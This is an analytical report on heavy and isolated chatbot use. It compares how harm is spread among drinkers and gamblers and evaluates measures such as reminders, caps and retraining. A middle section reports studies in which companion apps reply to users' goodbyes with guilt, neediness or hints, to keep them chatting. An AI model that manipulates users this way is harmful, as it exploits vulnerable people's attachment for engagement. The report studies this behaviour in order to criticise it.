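It is also hard to tell from a post whether the chatbot caused the problem or is the latest outlet for an older one. The daydreamer on Character.AI might have spent the same hours on novels or games. To find out, clinicians would need to assess heavy users in person and follow them over time. They would need to check whether the loss of control persists after treatment for any depression, anxiety or compulsive daydreaming, and whether it moves to another activity when the person gives up the chatbot.

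## How harm is spread among drinkers, gamblers and gamers, and what that suggests for chatbots

Nobody has yet measured how harm is divided between heavy and ordinary chatbot users. Researchers have measured it for alcohol and gambling, where a small share of people also accounts for much of the use. They disagree about whether prevention should target those heavy users or everyone.

### The prevention paradox

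The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose separated the question of why one person falls ill while another does not from the question of why an illness is more common in one population than in another. *Algorithmic hyperindividualisation and the transformation of vulnerability in substance use prevention* describes how this led him to contrast a high-risk strategy, which finds and protects susceptible people, with a population strategy, which tries to lower everyone's risk.

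Rose gave the example of Down's syndrome. In the figures he used, mothers aged 40 or over had by far the highest risk, but they had only about 1% of births and 13% of the affected babies. Mothers under 30 had about half of the affected babies, even though their risk was only 0.7 per 1,000, because they had 78% of all births.

Most of the people harmed by chatbots could likewise be outside the highest-risk group. Suppose a chatbot has a million users, 1% of whom are both heavy users and isolated. If 10% of this group and 0.5% of the other users come to harm in a year, that is 1,000 people in the group and 4,950 outside it. The isolated heavy users would have 20 times the risk of the other users but make up only 17% of the cases.

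In general, if a group makes up a fraction g of users and has R times the risk of everyone else, its share of the cases is

gR / (gR + 1 − g)

The share reaches half when R = (1 − g) / g. For a group of 1%, R has to be 99, so in this example almost half of heavy, isolated users would have to come to harm. For a group of 10%, R has to be only 9.

Suppose also that chatbot use causes all of these cases. A program that halved the risk for heavy, isolated users would prevent 500 cases, or one for every 20 people it reached. A design change that cut everyone's risk by a tenth would prevent 595 cases, but only one for about every 1,700 users. Rose originally used "prevention paradox" to mean that a measure can do a lot for a population but offer little to each person in it. Researchers who study alcohol and gambling mostly use the term for the distribution of cases that produces this result.

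Rose also warned that comparing individuals can miss a cause that affects everyone. If every adult smoked 20 cigarettes a day, lung cancer would look like a genetic disease, because studies would find only that some people are more susceptible than others. If nearly everyone comes to use chatbots, comparisons between users could single out isolated people while missing an effect on the whole population.

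### Who drinks the alcohol and who dies from it

The heaviest tenth of drinkers consume about half of all alcohol in many countries. The Centre for Alcohol Policy Research puts the share at 44.2% in Brazil and 55.3% in the United States, and the Institute of Alcohol Studies puts it at 54.1% in Australia. *Heavy drinking and contextual risk factors among adults in South Africa* reports a share of 70.3%.

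*Distributions of alcohol use and alcohol-caused death and disability in Canada* (Sherk, Churchill and colleagues, 2024) estimates how much of the harm from alcohol falls on the heaviest drinkers. It combines sales and survey data on drinking with published estimates of how each disease's risk rises with the amount a person drinks. The table gives the share for the heaviest tenth of drinkers of each sex.

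| Share of the heaviest tenth | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Alcohol consumed | 45.9% | 47.1% |
| Deaths caused by alcohol | 44.7% | 46.9% |
| Healthy years lost to death and disability | 50.2% | 46.3% |

The other nine-tenths of drinkers therefore accounted for slightly more than half of the deaths. These figures imply that, among men, the heaviest-drinking tenth were about seven times as likely as other drinkers to die from alcohol, and among women about eight times as likely. The heaviest tenth would have to be nine times as likely to account for half of the deaths.

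Some people in the top tenth drank amounts that most people would not call a lot. Men in this group drank at least 53 grams of pure alcohol a day, or nearly four standard Canadian drinks, and women drank at least 26 grams, or nearly two.

The heaviest drinkers' share of deaths is close to their share of alcohol because, in this model, risk rises roughly in line with consumption. If risk rose more steeply, their share of deaths would be larger. Suppose that nine people have one drink a day and a tenth person has eight. The tenth person drinks 47% of the alcohol and, if harm is proportional to drinking, bears 47% of the harm. If harm instead rises with the square of drinking, that person bears 64 / (64 + 9) = 88% of it. To estimate how much of the harm from chatbots falls on the heaviest users, researchers would therefore need to know how risk rises with use, as well as how much of the use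 those people account for.

*Gambling consumption and harm*, a systematic review, discusses gambling products with the opposite, "r-shaped" risk curve, where harm rises quickly at low levels of gambling and then levels off. With such a curve, harm is spread more evenly among gamblers than gambling itself is.

The result also depends on where researchers set the cutoff and which harms they count. Sherk and colleagues cite an earlier Canadian study in which the 12% of people who drank more than national guidelines advised accounted for 62% of alcohol-caused deaths. They also cite a Swiss study in which people who drank within the guidelines accounted for 87% of alcohol problems.

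Some harm comes from drinking a lot at once rather than a lot in total. O'Dwyer, Mongan and colleagues (2019), in *Drinking patterns and the distribution of alcohol-related harms in Ireland*, asked 4,338 drinkers about eight harms, such as fights, accidents and damage to their finances. The 6.9% who were dependent on alcohol reported 27.4% of the harms, about five times as many per person as everyone else. But 59% of the harms were reported by non-dependent drinkers who had six or more drinks in one sitting at least once a year, a group that made up 62% of drinkers. The survey probably understates the dependent drinkers' share, because it counted a weekly harm the same as one that happened twice.

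If very long conversations are the dangerous part of chatbot use, as some case reports suggest, ranking users by total hours would similarly miss many people at risk.

### Who loses the money in gambling

Online gambling is even more concentrated than drinking. Forrest and McHale (2022) analyzed British account data in *Patterns of Play Technical Report 2*. For online slots, casino games and similar products, the top 20% of accounts generated just over 90% of operators' revenue, according to NatCen, their research partner on the project. A later paper by the same two economists, reported in Vixio's *UK Study Affirms Online Gambling Dependence On High-Rollers*, found that the top 1% of online gamblers, who each staked more than £70,000 in a year, supplied about 37% of revenue. The top 5% supplied just over two-thirds, and the top 10% supplied 79%.

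A gambling operator's revenue is what its customers lose, but losses are an imperfect measure of harm. A £300 loss that makes someone miss the rent might do more harm than a wealthy person's £5,000 loss. NatCen reports that the most deprived areas had 29% of gaming accounts and 25% of the losses. People there lost slightly less per account than average, but each pound lost probably did more harm.

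### The dispute over low-risk gamblers

Researchers usually sort gamblers with the Problem Gambling Severity Index, a questionnaire about symptoms such as borrowing money to gamble and feeling guilty about gambling. Scores divide people into four groups: no-risk, low-risk, moderate-risk and problem gamblers. The groups reflect the symptoms people already have, not how much they gamble or a prediction of what will happen to them.

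In *Prevalence of gambling-related harm provides evidence for the prevention paradox*, Browne and Rockloff (2018) asked 1,524 Australian gamblers about 72 harms and weighted the answers to match the population of Victoria. For most harms, the lower-risk groups together accounted for more cases than problem gamblers did, even for serious harms such as job loss, the end of a relationship and domestic violence. Some rare and severe harms were exceptions.

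Delfabbro and King (2017), in *Prevention paradox logic and problem gambling*, had already objected to this kind of reasoning, arguing that studies misclassify some gamblers as low-risk, confuse gambling behavior with harm, and set the threshold for harm too low. Yes-or-no questions also understate harm among problem gamblers, because someone who argues with their family about gambling every night gives the same answer as someone who has done so once.

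Their objection about thresholds is the most important. In Victoria, the harm that people reported most often was having less spending money, which happens to anyone who pays for a hobby. Delfabbro, King and Georgiou (2022) argue that many of the harms low-risk gamblers report most often similarly reflect only spending time or money on gambling instead of something else.

Browne and Rockloff replied in *The dangers of conflating gambling-related harm with disordered gambling* (2017) that researchers shouldn't decide in advance which harms are real. For their own estimates of the total burden, they asked experts, gamblers and members of the public to judge how much a person's gambling problems reduced their quality of life, and respondents could answer "none at all". This method treats harm as a matter of degree, so a trivial loss counts for little or nothing.

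*The Evolution of Gambling-Related Harm Measurement* (Browne, Rawat and colleagues, 2021), a review by supporters of this approach, describes Australian results that show how much the method matters.

| How researchers measured harm | Problem gamblers' share |
|---|---|
| Lower scores on a wellbeing scale | 15.3% |
| Loss of quality of life, Tasmania | 17.8% |
| Count of 21 moderate to severe harms, New South Wales | About half |

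The first two rows depend heavily on how much harm researchers assign to each low-risk gambler. In one study from Victoria, problem gambling reduced quality of life by 0.44 and low-risk gambling reduced it by 0.13, on a scale where 1 is perfect health and 0 is a life not worth living. With those values, low-risk gamblers bear more total harm than problem gamblers if they outnumber them by more than 3.4 to 1. If the true loss for a low-risk gambler is only 0.03, that ratio rises to about 15 to 1.

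A loss of 0.13 seems high for people with few symptoms. It could be too high if the people judging it disapproved of gambling, or if low-risk gamblers had other problems that lowered their wellbeing. Browne and Rockloff accept that stigma may bias the estimates upward but think the bias would have to be very large to change their conclusion. They also acknowledge that nobody had yet subtracted the benefits of gambling, such as enjoyment, which could matter most for people who suffer little harm.

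Severe harm is more concentrated than mild harm. A systematic review, *Is there a health inequality in gambling related harms?*, found that lower-risk gamblers reported most of the harms, but the most severe ones, such as serious psychological distress, usually occurred among problem gamblers. Browne and colleagues describe a similar split in a Finnish survey. People with less severe loss of control over their gambling experienced most of the financial, emotional and work-related harms, while those with more severe loss of control experienced most of the damage to health and relationships.

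Each side is therefore right about a different total. Low-risk gamblers probably have most of the individual harms, and problem gamblers have a much larger share of the serious ones. The invented chatbot figures can also be read both ways. Heavy, isolated users have 17% of the cases, but they bear about half of the harm if each of their cases is five times as bad as anyone else's.

Much of the gambling dispute concerns symptoms, so it offers little evidence on whether time or spending identifies the people at risk. *The extent and distribution of gambling-related harms and the prevention paradox* (Canale, Vieno and Griffiths, 2016) tested that more directly with a British survey of 7,756 people. Gamblers who spent neither a lot of time nor a lot of money on gambling reported most of the harm.

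### Hours of play and screen time

Time spent is also a weak guide to harm from games and screens. In *A Large-Scale Test of the Goldilocks Hypothesis* (2017), Andrew Przybylski and Netta Weinstein analyzed a survey of 120,115 English 15-year-olds. Wellbeing tended to be highest among moderate screen users and lower among very light and very heavy ones.

Amy Orben and Przybylski then examined three surveys covering more than 350,000 adolescents in *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use* (2019). Those who used technology more tended to have lower wellbeing, but technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in wellbeing, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.06.

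Jean Twenge, Jonathan Haidt and colleagues replied that such averages combine activities and people that should be studied separately. In *Specification curve analysis shows that social media use is linked to poor mental health, especially among girls* (2022), they separated social media from other screen use, and girls from boys, and found stronger links to poor mental health. The same criticism applies to chatbots, since a measure of total use that combines homework with romantic role-play could hide a harm that comes from only one of them.

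Even a tiny correlation can produce a noticeable difference between the heaviest and lightest users. Suppose that 10% of adolescents have poor wellbeing, and that wellbeing and screen time both follow bell curves with a correlation of −0.06. About 12% of the heaviest tenth of users would have poor wellbeing, roughly one and a half times the rate of about 8% among the lightest tenth.

In *Time spent playing video games is unlikely to impact well-being* (2022), Matti Vuorre, Przybylski and colleagues avoided the errors in self-reported hours by using game companies' records of nearly 39,000 players of seven games over six weeks. They found that playing time had little or no effect on wellbeing. People's reasons for playing mattered more, and those who played because they wanted to had higher wellbeing than those who felt they had to. As with the chatbot trials, an average effect close to zero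 could still hide harm to a few players.

### How far the comparison applies to chatbots

Chatbot use is probably uneven, like drinking and gambling, but companies have not published figures showing how much of it comes from the heaviest users. The commercial incentives may also be similar. In England in 2013/14, 77% of alcohol went to people who drank more than the guidelines advised, according to the Recovery Research Institute's *What would alcohol sales look like if excessive and problem drinkers drank*. Sellers would lose much of their income if these people cut back. A chatbot company that earns money from advertising or in-app purchases also gains when people use its chatbot more. On a flat monthly subscription, a heavy user pays the same as a light one but costs more to serve. The company may still want people to form a habit, because habitual users are less likely to cancel.

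The comparison is weaker for dose. Researchers can estimate the risk of death at each level of drinking, and several countries publish guidelines for lower-risk drinking. *Striving Towards National Lower-Risk Gambling Guidelines* describes work toward similar advice for gambling. For chatbots, nobody has established how risk changes with time or number of messages, so a guideline of two hours a day, for example, would have no comparable basis.

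A gram of alcohol has much the same effect on the liver whatever the reason for drinking it, but an hour with a chatbot might be spent debugging software, practicing Spanish or discussing suicide. Much of the heaviest chatbot use is likely to be work, whereas few people gamble for a living.

Benefits make the comparison harder still. Sherk and colleagues estimated that, among the lightest-drinking fifth of women, alcohol prevented slightly more deaths than it caused. Any such benefit disappeared as women drank more. With chatbots, the people who gain most could be those with the least company, as the survey of older adults in Guangzhou suggested. Heavy, isolated users might therefore include both the people chatbots harm most and those they help most.

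The proposed risk group is also smaller than those in alcohol research. If a quarter of the heaviest tenth of chatbot users are isolated, the group is 2.5% of all users, and it would need 39 times everyone else's risk to account for half of the cases. Canada's heaviest drinkers have only seven or eight times the risk of other drinkers, even though alcohol is toxic. Heavy, isolated users are therefore unlikely to account for most of the mild harms, such as slightly greater loneliness, but they could account for a much larger share of the psychotic episodes or suicides linked to chatbots.

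## Product design and usage limits for heavy users

A company can change its chatbot for everyone or restrict only its heaviest users. Changing the product makes sense if the harm is mild and widespread. Restricting heavy users makes sense only if their long hours contribute to the harm and the restriction reduces those hours. Companies and lawmakers have adopted both kinds of measures, mostly without first testing them on chatbot users.

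### Break reminders

A break reminder interrupts a long session and suggests stopping, but the user can dismiss it and carry on. Several legal texts set a time after which a chatbot must show some kind of notice.

| Rule | Who gets the notice | When | What it tells the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | Users the operator knows are minors | At least every three hours of continuing interaction | To take a break, and that the chatbot is not human |
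| New York, companion law in force since November 2025 | All users | At the start of an interaction and at least every three hours | That they are not communicating with a human |
| China, draft rules of December 2025 on human-like AI services | All users | After two hours of continuous use | To pause |

California's SB 243 does not require break reminders for adults, including isolated ones. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, an earlier version required a notice at the start of every interaction and at least every three hours after that, whatever the user's age. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), requires the three-hour notice only for known minors and only "by default", which seems to allow it to be switched off.

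Three hours is also a long time to go without a reminder. Most regular companion users in Liu and colleagues' survey had sessions of half an hour or less. The law does not define a "continuing" interaction, so a teenager who opens an app twelve times a day for twenty minutes each time could spend four hours there without seeing a reminder.

OpenAI has added reminders to ChatGPT that suggest users of any age take a break during long sessions. Its October 2025 post on the change gives figures for the model's replies but not for how many people take the break.

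Research on other apps offers some indirect evidence. *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (Chen and Gero, 2026) summarizes earlier work in which goal reminders, time limits and delayed access reduced distraction and mindless scrolling but often annoyed users. *Can't Stop* (2026) compared the screen-time pop-ups that short-video platforms already use with designs that make scrolling gradually harder, and measured how soon people stopped. The paper acknowledges that this measure favors pop-ups, because people notice them immediately. Stopping sooner also doesn't mean using an app less, since a person can close it at a reminder and reopen it ten minutes later.

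A reminder is easy to add and probably does little harm. It may help someone who has lost track of time, but it is unlikely to persuade someone who is lonely at midnight and has decided to keep talking to stop.

### Reminders that the chatbot is not human

The notices in New York and California also state that the chatbot is artificial. Under SB 243, an operator must always disclose this to known minors, and to any other user if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled.

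Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study public health and media, argued in a February 2026 opinion paper that repeatedly reminding users that a chatbot isn't human may be useless or harmful. Their reasoning, as set out in UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, is that people in relationships with chatbots generally know their companion is a machine and become attached anyway. Many confide in it because it is a machine and won't judge them or spread gossip. Confiding tends to increase closeness, so a reminder could strengthen the attachment it is supposed to weaken. Reminders could also hurt someone who already feels isolated by telling them every few hours that their one source of support is not a person.

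The researchers' most serious concern is that a reminder could encourage a suicidal user to try to "join" the chatbot in its own reality. They cite one young person whose final message expressed that wish, but the message doesn't show that a reminder prompted it.

The two researchers' case that reminders don't help is stronger than their case that reminders do harm. If most attached users already know the chatbot isn't human, reminding them can't do much good. The prediction that reminders make isolated users lonelier is reasonable but needs testing. MSUToday (2026) reports that the researchers themselves call for work on how reminders affect emotional dependence and how best to phrase them.

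Other researchers still favor reminders, though none of them responds directly to the paper. Shen and colleagues, who analyzed Reddit accounts of chatbot addiction, suggest reminders within the chat and say that some users do not know chatbots aren't real (UBC News, *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?*, 2026). Zhang and colleagues recommend that systems that encourage self-disclosure state explicitly that the chatbot is not a person, has no feelings and can't replace human care.

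Part of this disagreement comes from considering different users. A notice that the chatbot is not human informs only people who were mistaken about that, and they learn it from the first notice. This favors a clear disclosure at the start over repeated reminders.

It is harder to decide when to repeat the reminder that a chatbot is not human. An article in Tech Policy Press suggested that lawmakers consider limiting periodic reminders to emotional or intimate conversations, to balance transparency with the benefits of a companion's human-like conversation. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo think reminders are likely to do the most harm in those conversations, when a person has come for comfort. A trial could test this by randomly varying when reminders appear and asking users about loneliness afterward.

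The wording may also fail to address the belief that matters, because someone can know that a chatbot isn't human and still think it has feelings that a goodbye would hurt. In the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, people who talked to relationship-seeking versions of a chatbot rated AI's apparent consciousness 11 points higher on a 100-point scale than people who used cold versions did. They also moved about 5 points toward believing that AI really is conscious.

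### Hard time caps

A cap locks users out once they reach a limit. Lawmakers have begun to move toward caps for children. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that the bills Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026 include limits on chatbot sessions.

Character.AI went further on its own by closing open-ended chat to minors in November 2025. It first limited them to two hours a day, then lowered the limit over several weeks. The change applied to all minors at once, so there is no comparison group of similar teenagers who kept their access. Some minors probably gave a false age or moved to another chatbot.

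The largest test of mandatory caps comes from video games. In 2019 China limited minors to 90 minutes of online play on ordinary days and three hours on public holidays, and banned play at night. *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming in one segment of the video games industry* (Zendle et al., 2023) examined more than 7 billion hours of play and found no reduction in heavy play. Accounts were about 1.14 times as likely to show heavy play in a given week after the rules as before, an increase the researchers considered too small to matter.

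The records did not identify which players were minors, so this is weaker evidence than it seems. If minors made up a fifth of heavy players and the rules halved heavy play among them, the total would fall by only a tenth, and a modest rise among adults could hide that. The study does show that a national time limit produced no visible drop in overall heavy play, even though the government had unusual power to enforce it.

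People respond better to limits they choose. In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song studied about 2,000 American smartphone users and gave some of them an app for setting their own daily limits. Having the option reduced their use of social media and similar apps by 22 minutes a day, or about 16%, over 12 weeks, which is a sizable effect for an optional tool. This suggests that many people want to spend less time on these apps. Some of the Reddit users in Shen and colleagues' study had likewise tried and failed to cut down on chatbots.

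Voluntary limits do not always work, though. When Ekaterina Ivanova and colleagues (2019) prompted new customers of an online gambling site to set a deposit limit, more of them did so, but the prompted customers lost about as much as those who got no prompt. Perhaps many chose limits too high to make a difference. In 2019 Britain instead cut the maximum stake on betting machines from £100 to £2. That rule restricts each bet rather than the customer's total time or spending, and it doesn't require anyone to work out who has a problem.

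The nearest equivalent for chatbots would be a limit on the length of a single conversation. OpenAI has acknowledged that safeguards can weaken as a conversation grows, so starting a new one after a few hundred messages might reduce the risk without reducing anyone's total use. But the reset would interrupt role-play and long projects, and a user attached to a companion could experience it as a loss.

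Companies could also slow people down without locking them out. Chen and Gero tested six designs that made each exchange with a chatbot harder, for instance by requiring a prompt of at least 20 words or by hiding the reply again after 15 seconds. All six made short writing tasks take longer and increased the workload for the 24 participants. Participants also changed how they worked to suit the constraints, and spent some effort managing the interface instead of thinking. The researchers also tried longer waiting periods, but dropped them because they seemed out of proportion to a short exchange and risked feeling punitive. They wanted to keep writers involved in their work, not to reduce use, so the study can't show whether friction would help someone who talks to an AI companion all evening. The results do suggest that adding friction for everyone would burden many users to reach a few.

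The effect of a usage cap on isolated users depends on what they do instead. Zhao and colleagues found that people became slightly less lonely during two weeks without AI assistants, but most of them used ChatGPT for productivity and had volunteered to stop. Someone who hits a limit at 11 p.m. and has nobody to call may switch to another chatbot. One company's cap is therefore much weaker than the break in that experiment, which covered AI assistants in general.

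### Replies that keep people from leaving

Some heavy use may result from product features designed to prolong it. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, examined how companion apps reply when a user says goodbye. They collected 200 replies from each of six apps, and two of the researchers judged whether each reply used emotional pressure to keep the user in the conversation.

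| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The paper's main figure of 37.4% is the average for the first five apps. With Flourish included, it would be 31.2%. The most common tactic, used in about a third of the manipulative replies, was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. About a fifth implied that the chatbot would suffer if abandoned, and 13% described physically holding the user back.

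The "1,200 real farewells" in the abstract came from simulated users of real apps. GPT-4o wrote the users' side of four exchanges, and the researchers then sent a standard farewell. The replies therefore show how the apps respond to a very new user. The apps might respond differently to someone who has used them for two years.

Flourish is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, and at the time it had neither advertising nor paid extras. Its result shows that a companion app can let users leave without manipulating them. It doesn't prove that advertising or paid extras cause the manipulation in other apps, because Flourish differs from them in many other ways.

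People who have long conversations probably encounter these tactics more often. In three sets of chatbot conversations, including one from Flourish, between 12% and 23% of conversations included a farewell, but the share was over half among those with the most messages. If 37% of farewells get a manipulative reply, about 4% of conversations would contain such a reply when 12% include a farewell, and about 19% would when half do.

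In an experiment, 1,161 American adults chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then sent a farewell. Each participant was randomly assigned to receive either a polite goodbye or one of five manipulative messages in reply.

| Reply to the farewell | Average time spent afterward | Messages sent afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Polite goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.23 |
| Hint at something more to say | 98 seconds | 3.60 |
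| Physical or coercive restraint | 63 seconds | 1.59 |
| Pressure to answer | 55 seconds | 1.46 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 0.98 |
| Claim to need the user | 42 seconds | 0.93 |

The increase in engagement of "up to 14×" that the paper reports is in the number of messages sent after the most effective reply, in which the chatbot hinted that it had one more thing to say. Time spent chatting rose about sixfold, from a very low base.

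The hint made people curious, while the other tactics mostly made them angry enough to write back. Enjoyment did not explain why they stayed. Of 250 people who kept writing after a manipulative reply, about three-quarters repeated that they were leaving. Over 40% were polite, and one person reassured the chatbot that it had been "more than enough".

The direct effect on total use looks small. On average, the five manipulative replies kept people chatting about 44 seconds longer than the polite one did. Someone who says goodbye five times a day and gets a manipulative reply 37% of the time would spend about 80 extra seconds a day, far less than the difference between an ordinary user and a heavy one. The effect on attached users could be larger, because the experiment capped the extra conversation at 10 minutes and used a chatbot that people had only just met. De Freitas and colleagues also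 found that the tactics made people more inclined to quit the app and to criticize it to others.

Making chatbots say goodbye politely is one of the easier measures to justify. Nobody loses anything of value, and a company doesn't have to find out who is isolated before making the change. For companion chatbots used by teenagers, *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) recommends "ease of exit", meaning the chatbot shows no jealousy, neediness or distress when someone leaves. It also recommends letting users delete the chatbot's memories of them.

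The law has been slow to address these design features. An earlier version of SB 243 required operators to take reasonable steps to avoid giving unpredictable rewards and encouraging more engagement, but the final text omits this duty. China's draft rules would have required emotional companion services to provide an easy way to exit and not obstruct users who want to leave.

### Less warmth and flattery

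Reducing a chatbot's warmth would affect everyone who uses it. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, which offers the best evidence on what that might do, warmer versions of a chatbot increased attachment without improving mental health. Participants also found them no more helpful than the cold versions (a difference of 0.2 points out of 100), so a company could make a chatbot less personal without making it less useful. Participants grew to like the cold versions better over the month.

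But attachment peaked at moderate warmth, so toning down an extremely effusive chatbot could make it more attractive and increase attachment. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and found that they had become more relationship-seeking over time. The median 2025 model scored 0.28 on the trial's scale, where 0 was the test model's normal behavior and 0.5 was the setting that produced the most attachment. Making a typical model more relationship-seeking would therefore move it closer to that peak.

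Participants who said goodbye to the coldest chatbot at the end of the study were more likely to feel worse afterward than those who said goodbye to the other versions (15.8% compared with 2.0–3.5%). Saying goodbye was optional, and 44% of participants did it. The 15.8% is probably only about 25 people, but it is a reason not to replace a friendly companion with a curt one.

Limiting the chatbot's memory, another way to make it less personal, made no measurable difference to participants' mental health, although they easily noticed whether it remembered them.

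Flattery is a separate problem. Kirk and colleagues varied humor, claims of feeling and personal interest, but they did not vary how readily the model agreed with people. A chatbot can be warm and still tell someone that their theory is wrong, which matters more than its tone when that person is developing a delusion. Reducing agreement would probably help moderate and well-connected users too.

### OpenAI's retraining against emotional reliance

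In October 2025, OpenAI announced that it had retrained ChatGPT's default model to respond better to psychosis, mania, suicidal thoughts and emotional reliance. More than 170 clinicians helped by writing ideal responses, rating the model's answers or advising on the approach. OpenAI estimated that replies falling short of its standards became 65–80% less common across these areas.

| How OpenAI tested the new GPT-5 | Compared with | Result |
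|---|---|---|
| Estimate from real conversations | GPT-5 of August 2025 | About 80% fewer undesired replies |
| Clinicians' ratings of difficult conversations (n = 507) | GPT-4o | 42% fewer undesired replies |
| Automated grading of difficult conversations | Previous GPT-5 | 97% of replies met the standard, up from 50% |

In OpenAI's example, a user says they prefer talking to AI over real people. The new model thanks them, says it is there to add to what people give them rather than replace it, and asks what makes these conversations feel easier.

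The three results are not directly comparable because they use different baselines and different conversations. An 80% reduction is also hard to interpret without a starting rate. It would leave 10% of replies in such conversations unsatisfactory if the starting rate was 50%, but only 1% if it was 5%. The clinicians' result is the most conservative of the three and perhaps the most informative, since the automated tests check the model against the same written standards that OpenAI used to train it. However, the clinicians agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time about whether a reply was desirable.

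All three tests measure what the model writes, not whether users became less dependent or saw more of their friends. A reply that encourages human contact could lead a lonely person to phone a cousin or to switch to a more accommodating chatbot. To find out, OpenAI could release a similar update to a random half of consenting users a month early and survey both halves. The original update reached everyone who used the default model, so OpenAI did not need to identify heavy or isolated users in advance.

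### Prompts toward human contact

OpenAI's approach follows common advice. The review *Recommendations for Mental Health Chatbot Conversations* found proposals that chatbots help users find human contacts, keep helpline numbers at hand and let each user name a trusted person for emergencies. The Reddit posts that Shen and colleagues studied give some support for this advice. Among people who had become emotionally attached to a chatbot, building real-world relationships helped reduce dependence the most, according to UBC News. Writing, drawing or gaming helped others.

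Those who managed to build relationships may have been less isolated or less unwell to begin with. A person who has no friend to call can't follow advice to call one, and may hear it as a reminder of what they lack. A specific suggestion, such as a local walking group on Thursday, would be easier to follow. Students in the British Columbia trial who texted a fellow student became less lonely, and they were given someone to text rather than told to find someone.

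Too much redirection can also feel like rejection. Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Chatbots Accommodate*, cite a finding that referral-heavy replies make people less motivated to seek help. In their own study, they audited how chatbots respond when users reveal distress, ask for help with personal problems or express significant beliefs, using about 47,000 turns of conversation. The turns came from 110 people who talked weekly for four weeks to a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and from Character.AI and Replika users who donated their chats.

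A language model sorted users' messages into five types and chatbots' replies into seven. For each chatbot, the researchers then estimated

π(a | s)

which is the probability of a reply of type a after a message of type s. They used inverse reinforcement learning, a method that works backward from behavior to the preferences that would best explain it. Overall, its predictions were about as accurate as simply counting how often each reply follows each message, so the results can be read in much the same way.

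When people described inner distress, GPT-4.1 offered advice more often than Character.AI (by 25 percentage points) or Replika (by 30 points). Replika mostly asked questions, and Character.AI had no dominant type of response, probably because the data mixed many characters.

GPT-4.1's replies also changed over the four weeks. After messages about inner distress, the probability of a follow-up question fell by about 8 percentage points a week, while the probability of a reply that pushed back, set a boundary or referred the person elsewhere rose by about 4 percentage points a week. Only 8% of that increase was real disagreement with the user, and almost all the rest was boundary-setting and referral.

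Chu and colleagues interpret this as gradual disengagement from people in distress. A less worrying explanation is possible, because the chatbot remembered earlier sessions and may have needed to ask less by the fourth week. The audit did not measure how users felt afterward, so it can't show whether fewer questions harmed them.

The researchers also compared users by psychological risk, based on depression, anxiety and loneliness scores. GPT-4.1 was 27 points less likely to ask high-risk users a follow-up question when they described distress about outside events. Replika, by contrast, asked high-risk users more questions about inner distress, by 26 points, and agreed with their beliefs less often. Character.AI showed no clear difference between risk groups when users were in distress.

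If the GPT-4.1 result holds up, the model asks the fewest questions of the users who most need it to find out what is wrong. But the researchers call these comparisons exploratory. Of the 518 differences they tested, only five survived their strictest correction, and all five concerned the subject of conversation rather than the user's psychological risk. The grouping also combines loneliness with depression and anxiety and ignores hours of use and number of friends, so it doesn't single out heavy, isolated users. In addition, the study used GPT-4.1, an older model, with minimal instructions rather than inside ChatGPT.

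### The cost of sudden withdrawal

Any measure that changes or removes a companion can hurt people who are attached to it. De Freitas and colleagues note that when Replika removed erotic role-play in early 2023, users described reactions resembling grief. The company later restored the feature for existing users. In August 2025, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5. Users protested, some of them describing the loss of a friend, and within days OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, when it said only 0.1% of users were still choosing the model each day, though with hundreds of millions of users that is still hundreds of thousands of people.

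Protests come from the most upset users, so they are weak evidence of how common such distress is. Kirk and colleagues' trial gives a better idea of how easily it arises. After a month of short weekday conversations, people had twice the odds of choosing to say a last goodbye to the chatbot as people who had talked to it once. Those who said goodbye reported more sadness about conversations ending (66 out of 100, compared with 36 for those who didn't). The participants were ordinary British adults using a research chatbot. Someone who has confided in the same companion every night for two years would presumably react more strongly.

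The social compensation account predicts that people will be distressed at losing a chatbot because they have lost real comfort. People whom the chatbot had made dependent would also be distressed, so distress does not show that the chatbot was good for the person. Only later outcomes can distinguish the two explanations, such as whether the person's loneliness returns to its earlier level, falls below it or stays high.

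Either way, abrupt removal is a poor method. A company can announce a change weeks ahead, phase it in and let people save their conversations. Character.AI's shrinking daily allowance for minors at least gave them some warning. Li and colleagues recommend change logs that tell users about safety-relevant updates, since a companion's personality and boundaries can shift without notice. OpenAI's routing of sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones could cause a milder form of the same shock if an attached user suddenly gets replies in a different voice at a bad moment. That risk may be worth taking when someone is suicidal, but it is harder to justify for ordinary sadness.

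### Time limits and the purpose of use

In the surveys, what people use a chatbot for predicts their wellbeing better than how much they use it, so fixed time limits are a poor fit. Suppose that a service has 100,000 users, of whom 5,000 exceed a daily cap and 12,000 use it mainly for companionship, about the same share as in the Character.AI survey. If companionship users are no more likely than others to exceed the cap, it will restrict 600 of them and leave the other 11,400 unrestricted. It will also restrict 4,400 people who use the service mainly for other purposes.

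The overlap may well be larger. In a survey before Kirk and colleagues' trial, heavy AI users were 11 times as likely as others to have sought companionship or emotional support from AI. If that figure is an odds ratio and applies here, about 2,700 of the 12,000 companionship users would exceed the cap. The cap would still miss the other 9,300, and nearly half of the people it restricted would be using the chatbot for other purposes.

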